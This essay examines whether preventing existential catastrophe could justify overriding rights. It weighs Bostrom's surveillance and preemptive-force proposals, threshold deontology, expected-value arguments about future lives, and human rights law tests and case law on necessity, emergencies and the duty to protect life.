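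The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

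Bostrom illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Other physicists would soon discover the secret, and no government could collect all the glass, metal and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people destroy many cities, and the authorities punish possession of the materials harshly, perhaps by execution on the spot.

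Bostrom thinks a general defence would require two new capacities. One is extremely effective preventive policing. In a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious activity, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output if it cost about 140 dollars per person a year.

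The other capacity is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons and to make them police their own citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state whose respect for privacy kept it from monitoring its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from the death of 15 per cent of its people, or 1.2 billion, so his argument depends on the size of the harm and does not require it to be irreversible.

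Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his proposal, presented it as a cure for every danger. When a reader objected, the essay's author agreed that Bostrom argues only "pro tanto", meaning that he offers one consideration in favour, which others may outweigh.

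### Whether only surveillance would work

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. The first point is true but matters little if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is more important, because people might delay or avoid the most dangerous inventions. But preventing research everywhere could also require a good deal of coercion.

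The third premise is harder to defend. Huemer doubts targeted restrictions because nobody can foresee every way of destroying the world. But constant monitoring also depends on foresight. If nobody has foreseen the method, an officer watching someone work in a kitchen may see only a person mixing chemicals. Monitoring does have some advantage, because it could still catch people who announce their plans or buy strange combinations of materials. Bostrom accepts that surveillance would work only if people could observe the preparations in time and tell them apart from harmless behaviour.

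Mistakes would also be common. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If a monitoring system identified all of them but also wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every person it correctly identified. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning people at that ratio. Support from a frightened public would not show that the imprisonment was justified.

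Narrower measures would protect against some dangers while infringing rights much less. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, and licences for amateur biologists. One of Huemer's readers proposed monitoring the dangerous machines instead of the people. Huemer replied that someone would disable the monitoring software. He may be right, but this shows only that the measure would sometimes fail, as universal surveillance would too. The third premise therefore remains a conjecture about future technology. It might become true, and it would then matter whether anything could justify overriding the rights of so many innocent people.

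### Preemptive force

Bostrom had defended a different kind of coercion in 2002. He imagined a laboratory that had just built an assembler, a machine that can construct almost anything atom by atom. Others would soon be able to copy it and use it to make tiny machines that destroy the biosphere, long before anyone had a defence. In this scenario, most states agree to restrict assemblers, but one refuses.

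In such a case, Bostrom thinks, other states may attack the country if persuasion and pressure have failed and inaction would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe. They should use no more force than is necessary to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. They may also owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for what their leaders did. He wanted people to discuss such cases in advance, because democracies would otherwise find it hard to act before they had seen a disaster, and the first disaster might leave no chance to act afterward.

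Bostrom gives two justifications for the attack. First, he describes going ahead with the technology as an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. If so, the attack defends other people's rights, as stopping a reckless neighbour does. Second, he says that the need to save humanity overrides the usual prohibition on violating a state's sovereignty. Only this second justification, or something like it, could justify the harm to bystanders. A cleaner who dies when the laboratory is bombed, for example, has threatened nobody and cannot be compensated afterwards.

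His conditions are strict, but the attacking states would judge for themselves whether they had met them. Suppose 20 states could attack, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is necessary. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 64 per cent. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. An unnecessary attack on a nuclear power could itself start a catastrophic war.

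### Threshold deontology

Premise 4 follows from threshold deontology, the view that people may override rights only when respecting them would allow more than a certain amount of harm. If the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 deaths, it is wrong to kill her to save 500 people but permissible to kill her to save 1,001. Below the threshold, the number of people saved makes no difference, whereas under consequentialism, killing one person to save two is already an improvement.

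Different rights can have different thresholds. In Thomson's case of the drug in the locked box, saving one child's life justifies breaking open the box but not killing its owner. The threshold for searching a house should likewise be much lower than for killing the people in it.

Nozick's phrase "catastrophic moral horror" leaves room for a threshold above which rights may be overridden, but he did not say where it would lie and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. The destruction of humanity would surely qualify if anything does. A follower of Nozick can therefore accept premise 5 without becoming a consequentialist, but his remark doesn't establish whether smaller or less certain dangers would also qualify.

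The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Why should preventing 1,001 deaths justify killing someone when preventing 1,000 does not? He adds that a threshold can give someone a reason to put more people in danger. Suppose the threshold is 1,001 and exactly 1,000 people are in danger, so killing an innocent person to save them is not permitted. Someone who wanted to save them would have a reason to lure one more person into danger, because the killing would then be permissible and would save all 1,001.

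A rule against counting people whom someone has deliberately put in danger would prevent the trick, but it would not explain why an innocent person should die because someone else arrived by accident. Defenders can say that the threshold is a vague region within which reasonable people may draw the line in different places, as countries do when they set a voting age even though people mature gradually. This is a fair reply to the charge that the exact number is arbitrary, but it is less satisfying when someone's life depends on that number.

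Setting the threshold at existential catastrophe would not avoid the need to choose a number, because somebody would still have to decide how small a chance of recovery makes a catastrophe irreversible. The threshold would mark a real difference, since nobody who survived such an event could put things right. But it would also forbid killing one person to save 7 billion if the remaining billion could rebuild civilisation.

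Alexander's objection is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know exactly where the threshold lies. It doesn't make absolute rights more plausible, because a believer in absolute rights would have to let everyone die rather than infringe one innocent person's right. An arbitrary threshold seems easier to accept than that. Still, whoever sets the threshold has great power, and a government that wants to override a right will be tempted to set it low.

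### Certain and expected deaths

A threshold stated in deaths must specify whether it counts certain or expected deaths. Suppose again that the threshold is 1,000. Killing an innocent person to save 8,000 people who would otherwise certainly die meets it. Killing her to remove a one in a million chance that all 8 billion people will die prevents the same number of expected deaths. But in the second case, there is a 999,999 in a million chance that nobody else was going to die and her death achieved nothing.

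If rights may be overridden only when deaths are certain, hardly any real danger will qualify. The police could not infringe an innocent neighbour's rights to stop a plot that had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. If expected deaths are enough, a tiny chance of a large disaster can justify almost anything. A more reasonable rule would require both a large expected harm and a substantial probability. Bostrom's defence of preemptive force likewise requires a high probability of catastrophe.

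The probability that matters is the chance that a measure would prevent the catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of going extinct this century, and killing someone would reduce this to 19.9999 per cent. Although the danger is serious, the killing has only a one in a million chance of preventing extinction.

Applying a minimum probability to each act separately would be too strict for small infringements. If one of a million houses contains a deadly weapon, each search has a one in a million chance of finding it, but searching them all would almost certainly succeed. The government should then justify the programme as a whole, and it has to count the burden on all million households.

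### Future lives

So far the calculation has counted only people now alive. Huemer supposes that humanity could last for another million years, with an average of 8 billion people living for 80 years each. That gives

(8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁶ years) ÷ 80 years per life = 10¹⁴ lives,

or 100 trillion. A decision with a one in a million chance of ending humanity this century then has an expected cost of 100 million lives. This is 12,500 times the 8,000 expected deaths among the living. The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, which Bostrom used in his 2013 paper, raises the expected cost to 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

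| People counted | Number of lives | Expected loss from a one in a million risk | Risk with an expected loss of 8,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 8,000 | One in a million |
| Future lives, on Huemer's figures | 100 trillion | 100 million | One in 12.5 billion |
| Future lives, on Bostrom's figure | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | One in 1.25 trillion |

On the largest figure, killing a billion people to remove a one in a million risk of extinction would appear to save far more lives in expectation than it took, provided the killing did not create new risks. And if 8,000 expected deaths are enough to override a right, then so is a one in 1.25 trillion chance of extinction. An official could claim that a newspaper, a religious sect or any other group posed a risk that small, and nobody could prove otherwise.

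The official also could not show that closing the newspaper was the safer choice. The newspaper might have exposed an unsafe laboratory ten years later. When the probabilities are this small, people can invent a danger to justify either choice, so the calculation supports closing the newspaper no better than leaving it alone. This is a good reason to require evidence that a measure will substantially reduce a danger.

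The definition of existential catastrophe affects which of these numbers seems relevant. If the definition is based on lost expected value, it is natural to also count every future life in the threshold for overriding rights. Under the scope-and-irreversibility definition, later generations matter to whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe, but this doesn't imply that their number weakens the rights of people now alive. Someone can therefore call extinction an existential catastrophe because nobody would remain to carry on, and still count only the living when deciding whom a government may harm to prevent it. People who think each possible future life matters as much as an existing one will reject this restriction.

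### High risk and a short future

Huemer's figure depends on humanity lasting a million years if it avoids the present danger. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that we live in very dangerous times. In his simple model, described earlier, a future with a constant risk *r* of extinction each century is worth (1 − r)/r centuries, or four at a risk of 20 per cent. Halving the risk in the present century alone raises this to 4.5 centuries. If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, the future would be worth 49 centuries, and halving the present century's risk would raise that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. Thorstad concludes that a higher estimate of the danger does not make the same proportional reduction in the present century's risk any more valuable.

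Huemer's assumptions about population imply that about 10 billion people live in each century. At a continuing risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future contains about 40 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. If humanity survives the present century, the expected future in the model is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. An added one in a million risk this century therefore reduces the expected number of future lives by about 50,000. That is only about six times the expected loss among people now alive, and far below Huemer's 100 million.

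The result is different if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent per century. Thorstad calculates that reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not reach the safe period anyway.

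Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to be safe soon. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A deadly virus or a hostile machine could probably reach a nearby settlement.

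A supporter of surveillance could reply that it would bring the safety Thorstad doubts. In his model, reducing the risk by 90 per cent in every century, from 20 to 2 per cent, raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49. That gain of 45 centuries would be 450 billion lives. But the surveillance would have to keep working for thousands of years, which makes it much harder to describe as an emergency measure.

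Thorstad's argument also does not weaken the case for protecting living people. If everyone now alive faces a 20 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe, the expected number of deaths is 1.6 billion. He accepts that some efforts to reduce the risk may be worth their cost for the sake of present people alone. The model therefore weakens the appeal to vast numbers of future people, but it does not show that the threshold cannot be met.

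### Adding up small claims

The calculations assume that many people's small chances of death can add up to something more important than one person's life. Moreno, in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), examines what follows if they cannot. She starts with the philosopher John Taurek's case in which five people each need a fifth of a drug to survive, while a sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek denied that saving the five is better overall. It is better for each of the five and worse for David, but there is no further person for whom it is better that five people live rather than one.

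Moreno adopts the philosopher Weyma Lübbe's proposal to toss a coin between David and the group, which gives each person the greatest chance of survival compatible with equal chances for all. She admits that ignoring numbers becomes harder to accept as they grow, since ten thousand deaths in separate accidents seem clearly worse than one. However, she thinks a plausible version of the view should compare how much each person stands to lose. If the five needed the drug only for a broken hand, David's claim would be much stronger.

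Comparing claims one person at a time helps explain why it is wrong to kill someone to remove a one in a million risk of death to everyone. She would certainly die, while each of the others would avoid only a one in a million chance of death, so nobody else's claim is nearly as strong as hers. Across 8 billion people, the risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but no individual can cite that total as her own complaint.

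Greaves and MacAskill object that any plausible theory must let very high stakes override ordinary moral constraints, as when a natural disaster threatens millions of people. Moreno replies that people may have reason to agree in advance to a policy of saving the greater number. If nobody knows whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, the policy gives each person a better chance of survival. This reasoning supports ordinary emergency planning, but Moreno denies that it extends to future generations. People alive today already know that they belong to the present generation, which such a policy would give low priority.

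An existential risk threatens everyone, including anyone who might be killed to prevent it. If humanity is certain to die tomorrow unless somebody kills one innocent person today, she loses only a day by being killed. Her claim is then much weaker than that of any one person who could live for decades more, so there is no need to add claims together. If the chance of extinction is only one in a million, killing her almost certainly deprives her of the rest of her life. So even someone who refuses to aggregate claims should treat near-certain extinction very differently from a remote chance of it, although a strict believer in side constraints would still object to killing her.

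Moreno's view is also a weaker objection to surveillance than to killing. Everyone would lose privacy and gain some safety, so each person could ask whether the exchange was worthwhile for her. Few people would wear a camera around their necks for life to avoid a one in a million chance of death, but many might to avoid a one in six chance. But people with unpopular beliefs would have more to fear from being watched, and could reasonably refuse an exchange that suited the majority.

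### Permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a totalitarian government might become permanent, and that fear of other catastrophes could help bring this about. Past totalitarian regimes had two weaknesses. New leaders sometimes lost faith in the system, as happened in the Soviet Union, and freer countries showed people that they could live better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might help its rulers detect dissent and choose loyal successors.

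If Caplan is right, surveillance meant to prevent one existential catastrophe could cause another. Suppose humanity has a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century without worldwide surveillance, and that surveillance would reduce this to 0.5 per cent but create a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk of existential catastrophe would then rise from 2 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

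The risk of a takeover also grows with time, because small yearly chances add up. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, a malicious group would probably take over the system within a thousand years. The new rulers could then use the system to stop any revolt, so a single takeover might be permanent. In Thorstad's model, surveillance would have to last for many centuries to secure a long future, and Caplan's argument shows why keeping it that long is dangerous.

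Bostrom shares the concern, warning that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Huemer suggests watching officials most closely of all. This would help, but only if someone outside their control could see the recordings and act on them.

Even without a takeover, permanent surveillance might make life worse. One of Huemer's readers pointed out that a tyranny that halved the quality of 100 trillion future lives would be as bad as losing 50 trillion of them. As with MacAskill and Assadi's strong world government, a measure that permanently makes the future 5 per cent less valuable is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by roughly 5 percentage points. This is true however many future lives there would be, so their vast number, which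 seemed to justify almost any sacrifice, makes no difference when the sacrifice is also permanent. Removing a one in a million risk would not justify making every later life even one part in 100,000 worse.

These objections are weakest in the case that worries Bostrom most. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, and humanity would almost certainly be destroyed without surveillance, even a 30 per cent chance of permanent tyranny might be the better gamble. Someone who thought life under the tyranny would be worse than death could still refuse the gamble. But anyone else who rejected surveillance in every possible case would have to claim an absolute right to privacy, which is hard to defend when the alternative is almost certain death for everyone, including the people whose privacy it protects.

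No known technology has yet put humanity in that position. Present evidence much better supports measures aimed at particular dangers, such as Bostrom's proposal to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would require the companies to check their customers' orders, but it would not require anyone to wear a camera.

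## How people can coordinate within rights

A rule that makes DNA companies check every customer burdens thousands of scientists who have endangered nobody, so governments cannot justify it to them as self-defence. The rule might still respect their rights if they agreed to it, if they would have agreed under fair conditions, if they owe others a share of the work of staying safe, or if the freedom to do research never included buying dangerous DNA unchecked.

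### Paying people to agree

Actual consent is the safest ground for a restriction, since someone who freely accepts it can hardly complain that it violates her rights. People who would lose by an agreement may still accept it if the others pay them. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-destroying chemicals, set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out until then, had both joined by 1992. The members also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with nonmembers.

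Holdouts remain the main difficulty when an agreement needs everyone, because each government has a reason to exaggerate its price. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a partial remedy. If AI systems were secure enough, negotiators could share sensitive information with a trusted intermediary without disclosing it more widely. For example, if a government demanded 50 billion dollars to close some laboratories when the real cost was 3 billion, the intermediary could examine the accounts and tell the other governments only that the demand was far too high. This would expose a bluff, but it would not persuade a government that openly demands the 50 billion because it knows the treaty cannot work without it.

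Paying people to stop endangering others can look like paying protection money. If everyone has a right not to face a serious risk of death, a reckless laboratory that takes money to stop is charging people for something they are already entitled to, and a generous price would encourage others to start dangerous projects. It seems more reasonable to pay what stopping costs, such as new equipment or lost wages, than to pay as much as the endangered people would give to end the threat. Treaties raise a separate problem, because a government can sign one without its citizens' consent, as a dictator does.

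### Coercion by agreement

The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought that people could not protect shared resources by appealing to each other's consciences. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taxes were one of his examples. People don't have to enjoy paying them, but they accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience.

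However, a majority's agreement does not mean that the minority has consented. This matters for Hardin's main proposal, which was to end the freedom to have as many children as one likes. He urged readers to reject the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because it stood in the way. If a majority vote were enough to justify such a restriction, rights would protect people only from what the majority already opposed.

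Some philosophers therefore ask what everyone would accept under fair conditions, for instance if nobody knew whether they would be a scientist or a patient. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for 100 dollars on Monday, before he learned its value, but that does not entitle anyone to take it for 100 dollars on Wednesday.

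Surgeons rely on hypothetical consent to operate on an unconscious patient only because they cannot ask her. Governments can ask most of their citizens but not people who will be born in 2150, for whom hypothetical consent may be the best anyone can do. For living people, asking what they would agree to is mainly a way to check that a rule is fair. If it is, its fairness justifies it, and hypothetical consent adds little.

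### A fair share of the work

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle of fairness in 1955, and John Rawls later developed it. Under this principle, people who restrict their own liberty for a joint scheme have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. A laboratory that benefits from the safety of its rivals' precautions would therefore owe them the same precautions, even if it never agreed to take them.

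Nozick replied with a story about a neighbourhood of 365 adults. Some of them find a public address system and set up a rota in which each adult spends one day a year playing records, telling jokes or reading the news. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day when it came, even if you had gained from the scheme, because other people cannot put you under an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. For the same reason, he thought, someone cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment.

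Nozick's argument is convincing about broadcasts of records and jokes, which his neighbour can live well without. The political philosopher George Klosko answered that some public goods are different, because practically everyone needs them whatever else they want. On his view, people owe a share of the cost of such goods if the benefits are worth the cost and the burdens are fair. National defence was his standard example, and the survival of humanity seems an even clearer one, because nobody can pursue any plan after an extinction.

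Because the principle requires only a fair share from each person, it supports taxes and routine precautions much better than it supports asking one person to give up her life, or her liberty for a month. It also gives those who bear an unusual burden a claim on everyone else. If 10,000 people stay at home to contain an outbreak, millions of others benefit and should, in fairness, replace the lost wages. A dissenter who doubts that the danger exists will say that she gets no benefit, and answering her requires evidence about the danger.

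### No right to endanger everyone

One could also deny that there is any conflict. Owning a knife does not include permission to stab people with it, so a law against stabbing takes nothing from the owner. Likewise, freedom of research may never have included permission to expose 8 billion people to a deadly virus. If so, a government that stopped such research would infringe no right and owe no compensation.

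This seems right for conduct that is known to be very dangerous. But any government can use the same reasoning to deny that its policies conflict with rights. Officials could say that freedom of movement never included leaving a quarantined district, or that privacy never covered conversations a terrorist might have. By this definition, the person they confine or record has lost no right, and so has no basis for asking whether a milder measure would have worked. As with Feinberg's hiker in the cabin, it is more honest to admit that harmless people still have these rights and that the authorities are infringing them for a good reason.

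It is therefore best to apply the claim only to people whose own conduct creates a substantial risk. For everyone else, there must be a different justification that officials can apply to a particular case.

### The tests in human rights law

Lawyers already have such a procedure. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, binds more than 170 states, though China has signed it without ratifying it. Governments may limit many of the rights in it, such as freedom of movement and assembly. The courts, and the committee of experts that monitors the treaty, ask roughly four questions about a limit:

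1. **Legality:** does a public law authorise it, in terms precise enough for people to know what the law requires?
2. **Legitimate aim:** does it serve a purpose such as public safety or health?
3. **Necessity:** would a less restrictive measure work about as well?
4. **Proportionality:** is the benefit large enough to justify the burden?

Preventing extinction is plainly a legitimate aim, so nearly all the argument will be about the other three. Suppose the yearly chance that a pathogen escapes from a city's laboratories is 1 per cent. Better air filters would reduce it to 0.3 per cent, and adding a permanent night-time curfew would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. If "about as well" allows a difference of 0.1 percentage points, the curfew is unnecessary. If it does not, judges still have to ask whether the extra reduction justifies confining a whole city every night. It clearly does not for a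 mild pathogen, but the answer is less obvious for one that could kill everyone, so officials need to show that the extra reduction is real and not a guess.

### Predictable law

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) treats the requirement of legality as the main difference between a state and a bandit. At its best, state force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules even a fairly slow learner can master, so people who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them.

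Yudkowsky expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if anyone builds it. He wants a treaty that confines the most powerful computer chips to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Member states would announce beforehand that they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. This clear threat is meant to make an attack unnecessary. He thinks wars have started because a leader failed to predict a military response, as Saddam Hussein did when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

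He thinks who should make the rules for a product depends on whom it endangers. If it harms only informed customers, the choice is theirs. Tobacco smoke harms bystanders, so cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. A product that could kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. By the same reasoning, he rejects private violence against AI companies, because stopping one researcher or firm would only leave the work to others.

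Yudkowsky admits that a predictable law can be terribly unjust, like one that makes peasants hand over two-thirds of their harvest, so legality is only one of the tests. A commenter on the essay objected that states are not always the predictable party. In the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be defending established law against a king who was breaking it, and prosecutors today can choose whom to charge. This is a fair objection to trusting a government just because it is a government, but it supports requiring predictable law, since Parliament's complaint was that the king ignored the law.

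Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons to show that a treaty can work without a world tyranny. Far fewer countries have them than pessimists forecast in the 1940s and 1950s, but nine now do, including North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The precedent shows that law can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but it is less reassuring when a single violation could end humanity.

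*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a reply to the essay, borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander in which the world consists of many small nations with different ways of life, and a global body may overrule them only to make sure that anyone can leave. An agency against existential risk would need an equally narrow task, because people could not move away from a body with power over the whole world as they can from a bad nation.

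### Emergencies

Article 4 of the Covenant allows governments to suspend some rights in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". They must proclaim the emergency officially and notify the other member states. Each measure must be strictly required by the situation, must respect the state's other international obligations, and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

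British judges applied a similar clause of the European Convention on Human Rights in 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain had suspended the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they still ruled against the detentions because the government had left British suspects free, and those suspects could be just as dangerous. If the government could manage the danger from citizens by other means, it had not shown that detaining foreigners was strictly required.

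No emergency allows a government to suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Covenant also always protects people from imprisonment merely for failing to fulfil a contract, punishment under retroactive criminal laws, and loss of their status as persons before the law. The right to life forbids only "arbitrary" killing, so the police may still shoot an attacker when nothing else will save his victims. The ban on torture has no such qualification, so it applies even when the survival of every nation is at stake.

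The law can reasonably be stricter on this than a threshold deontologist, who might accept torturing one person if it would save everybody. If officials may torture in one extreme case, they have an incentive to believe that the case has arrived, and a court would correct their mistake too late for the victims.

*Democratising Risk* contains much evidence that governments misuse emergencies. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which gave the authorities wide new powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The threat of nuclear war led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch. In one study of natural disasters, more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and bad government may lead to both excessive executive power and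 poorly built houses. But it gives some reason to doubt that people become safer by accepting emergency powers.

Emergency powers also fit existential risk poorly because the Covenant's committee expects them to be temporary. A government that invoked Article 4 because people know how to make a deadly virus might never restore the suspended rights, since that knowledge could last indefinitely. Lasting precautions should have to pass the ordinary tests for restricting rights.

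### The duty to protect life

The same treaties that restrict governments also require them to act. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul caused a landslide that killed 39 people in the slum below. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew of the danger and failed to take obvious precautions.

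Voeneky (2018), in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks whether binding human rights could be a foundation for governing these risks. She focuses on risks from science and technology, because humans are fully responsible for those, and notes that earlier proposals had largely ignored human rights. She argues that if human rights can support a legitimate worldwide regime, this greatly weakens some scientists' claim that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants".

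Her earlier project outline, *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, connects the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, with the rights to life, health and scientific freedom. This combination is attractive because most governments already accept these rights, while hardly any accept a theory about the value of 10¹⁶ future lives. But it does not settle how to weigh one right against another. For example, a ban on virus research might prevent a deadly accident but delay a treatment that would have saved lives.

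Courts have recently applied the duty to protect to a danger that affects the whole world. In the *KlimaSeniorinnen* case, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to deadly heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. In April 2024 the European Court ruled, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The judges held that this right includes effective protection by the state from serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. Switzerland had failed, among other things, to set a quantified limit on its future emissions.

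Switzerland's share of world emissions is tiny, so no Swiss law could stop the heatwaves. The judges did not accept this as an excuse. A state can be responsible if it fails to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. Otherwise, each of 200 governments could excuse its inaction on a collective danger by blaming the others. The judges left governments considerable freedom to choose their methods, but much less to decide whether to pursue the aim at all.

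The ruling has limits that matter for existential risk. The judges said that the state's legal duties are owed to people now alive, though they took the burden on later generations into account. On the same day they rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts and the other states had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal. A farmer endangered by a foreign laboratory would face the same jurisdictional obstacle. The judges also require a threat to life to be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, so a speculative danger may not qualify.

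The International Court of Justice unanimously found in a July 2025 advisory opinion that states have duties under general international law to cooperate and to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. These duties bind even states that leave the climate treaties. A state that breaches them may have to stop the conduct and repair the damage. The opinion is not binding in itself. Repair would be impossible after human extinction, but the duty to prevent harm applies before the damage occurs.

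The judges called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" without using a technical definition, and the phrase does not show that they expected humanity to die out. *Existential anxiety, psychological flexibility, and deep resilience to climate crises* points out that people who fear the loss of fossil-fuel and manufacturing industries use the same language. A government should therefore have to prove how large a danger is, whatever it calls the danger.

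### Five measures

A government that accepts its duty to protect people from existential risks might consider a tax for asteroid detection, licences for dangerous materials, quarantine, monitoring of everyone, or a preemptive strike. These measures differ greatly in what people lose and how much of it they can get back.

| Measure | Main right at stake | What stopping it restores | What nobody can restore |
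|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tax | Property | Next year's money | Very little, since a refund is possible |
| Licences for dangerous materials | Freedom of research | The chance to do the work | Lives that a delayed discovery would have saved |
| Quarantine | Liberty and movement | Freedom to leave home | The lost weeks, or a missed deathbed |
| Monitoring of everyone | Privacy | Future privacy, if the rulers allow it | Secrets that others have already copied |
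| Preemptive strike | Life | Peace, if nobody retaliates | The dead |

A small asteroid tax is easily compatible with individual rights. The European Convention protects property but expressly allows taxes. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that estimates of the chance of extinction from natural threats are extremely low in the literature, which limits how large a tax can be justified. Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, or one in 100 million a year. If people value a one-in-a-million reduction in their risk of death at 10 dollars, removing the whole danger is worth 10 cents a year to each of them, or 800 million dollars worldwide. Counting smaller impacts that would destroy only a city justifies a somewhat higher tax, as does counting future generations, but this reasoning would not justify a tax of 100 dollars each.

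Licences are harder to assess because they can stop valuable work. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The experiment showed that guarding the remaining stocks of smallpox is no longer enough. Checking DNA orders against a short list of sequences is a narrow response. *A Duty to Protect from Science* argues that governments restricting research for security reasons must still respect the human right to science, which covers its benefits for humanity as a whole. Applicants should therefore get reasons, a deadline and an appeal. The legality test is hard to meet here because a precise public list of forbidden sequences might help someone misuse them. A government could publish the criteria and let an independent panel see the list.

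Quarantine restricts each person more, but usually for a short time. In 1900 San Francisco officials quarantined Chinatown because of plague but exempted houses there that belonged to non-Chinese people. A federal judge ended the quarantine, finding that it discriminated and that crowding some 10,000 people together was more likely to spread the disease than to stop it. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for confining a man with HIV in hospital for about a year and a half in total without showing that milder measures would fail. A few weeks' isolation for people who may carry a new and deadly virus could pass the tests that both these measures failed, as long as the public pays for their food and lost wages.

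Monitoring everyone would fail the necessity test today, because governments have not tried narrower measures first. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected a much less intrusive practice, ruling that Britain could not keep the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted suspects indefinitely. The law does not ban all large-scale surveillance, however. In 2021 the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only under independent authorisation and supervision. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, finds little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. It adds that the armies, large technology firms and powerful states most likely to create the worst dangers often control the surveillance too.

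If one person in a kitchen really could destroy humanity, universal surveillance might become necessary. It would still be the hardest to reverse of all the measures that kill nobody, because people who wanted to end it would have to organise while the authorities listened. Opponents of a tax, by contrast, are free to organise for its repeal.

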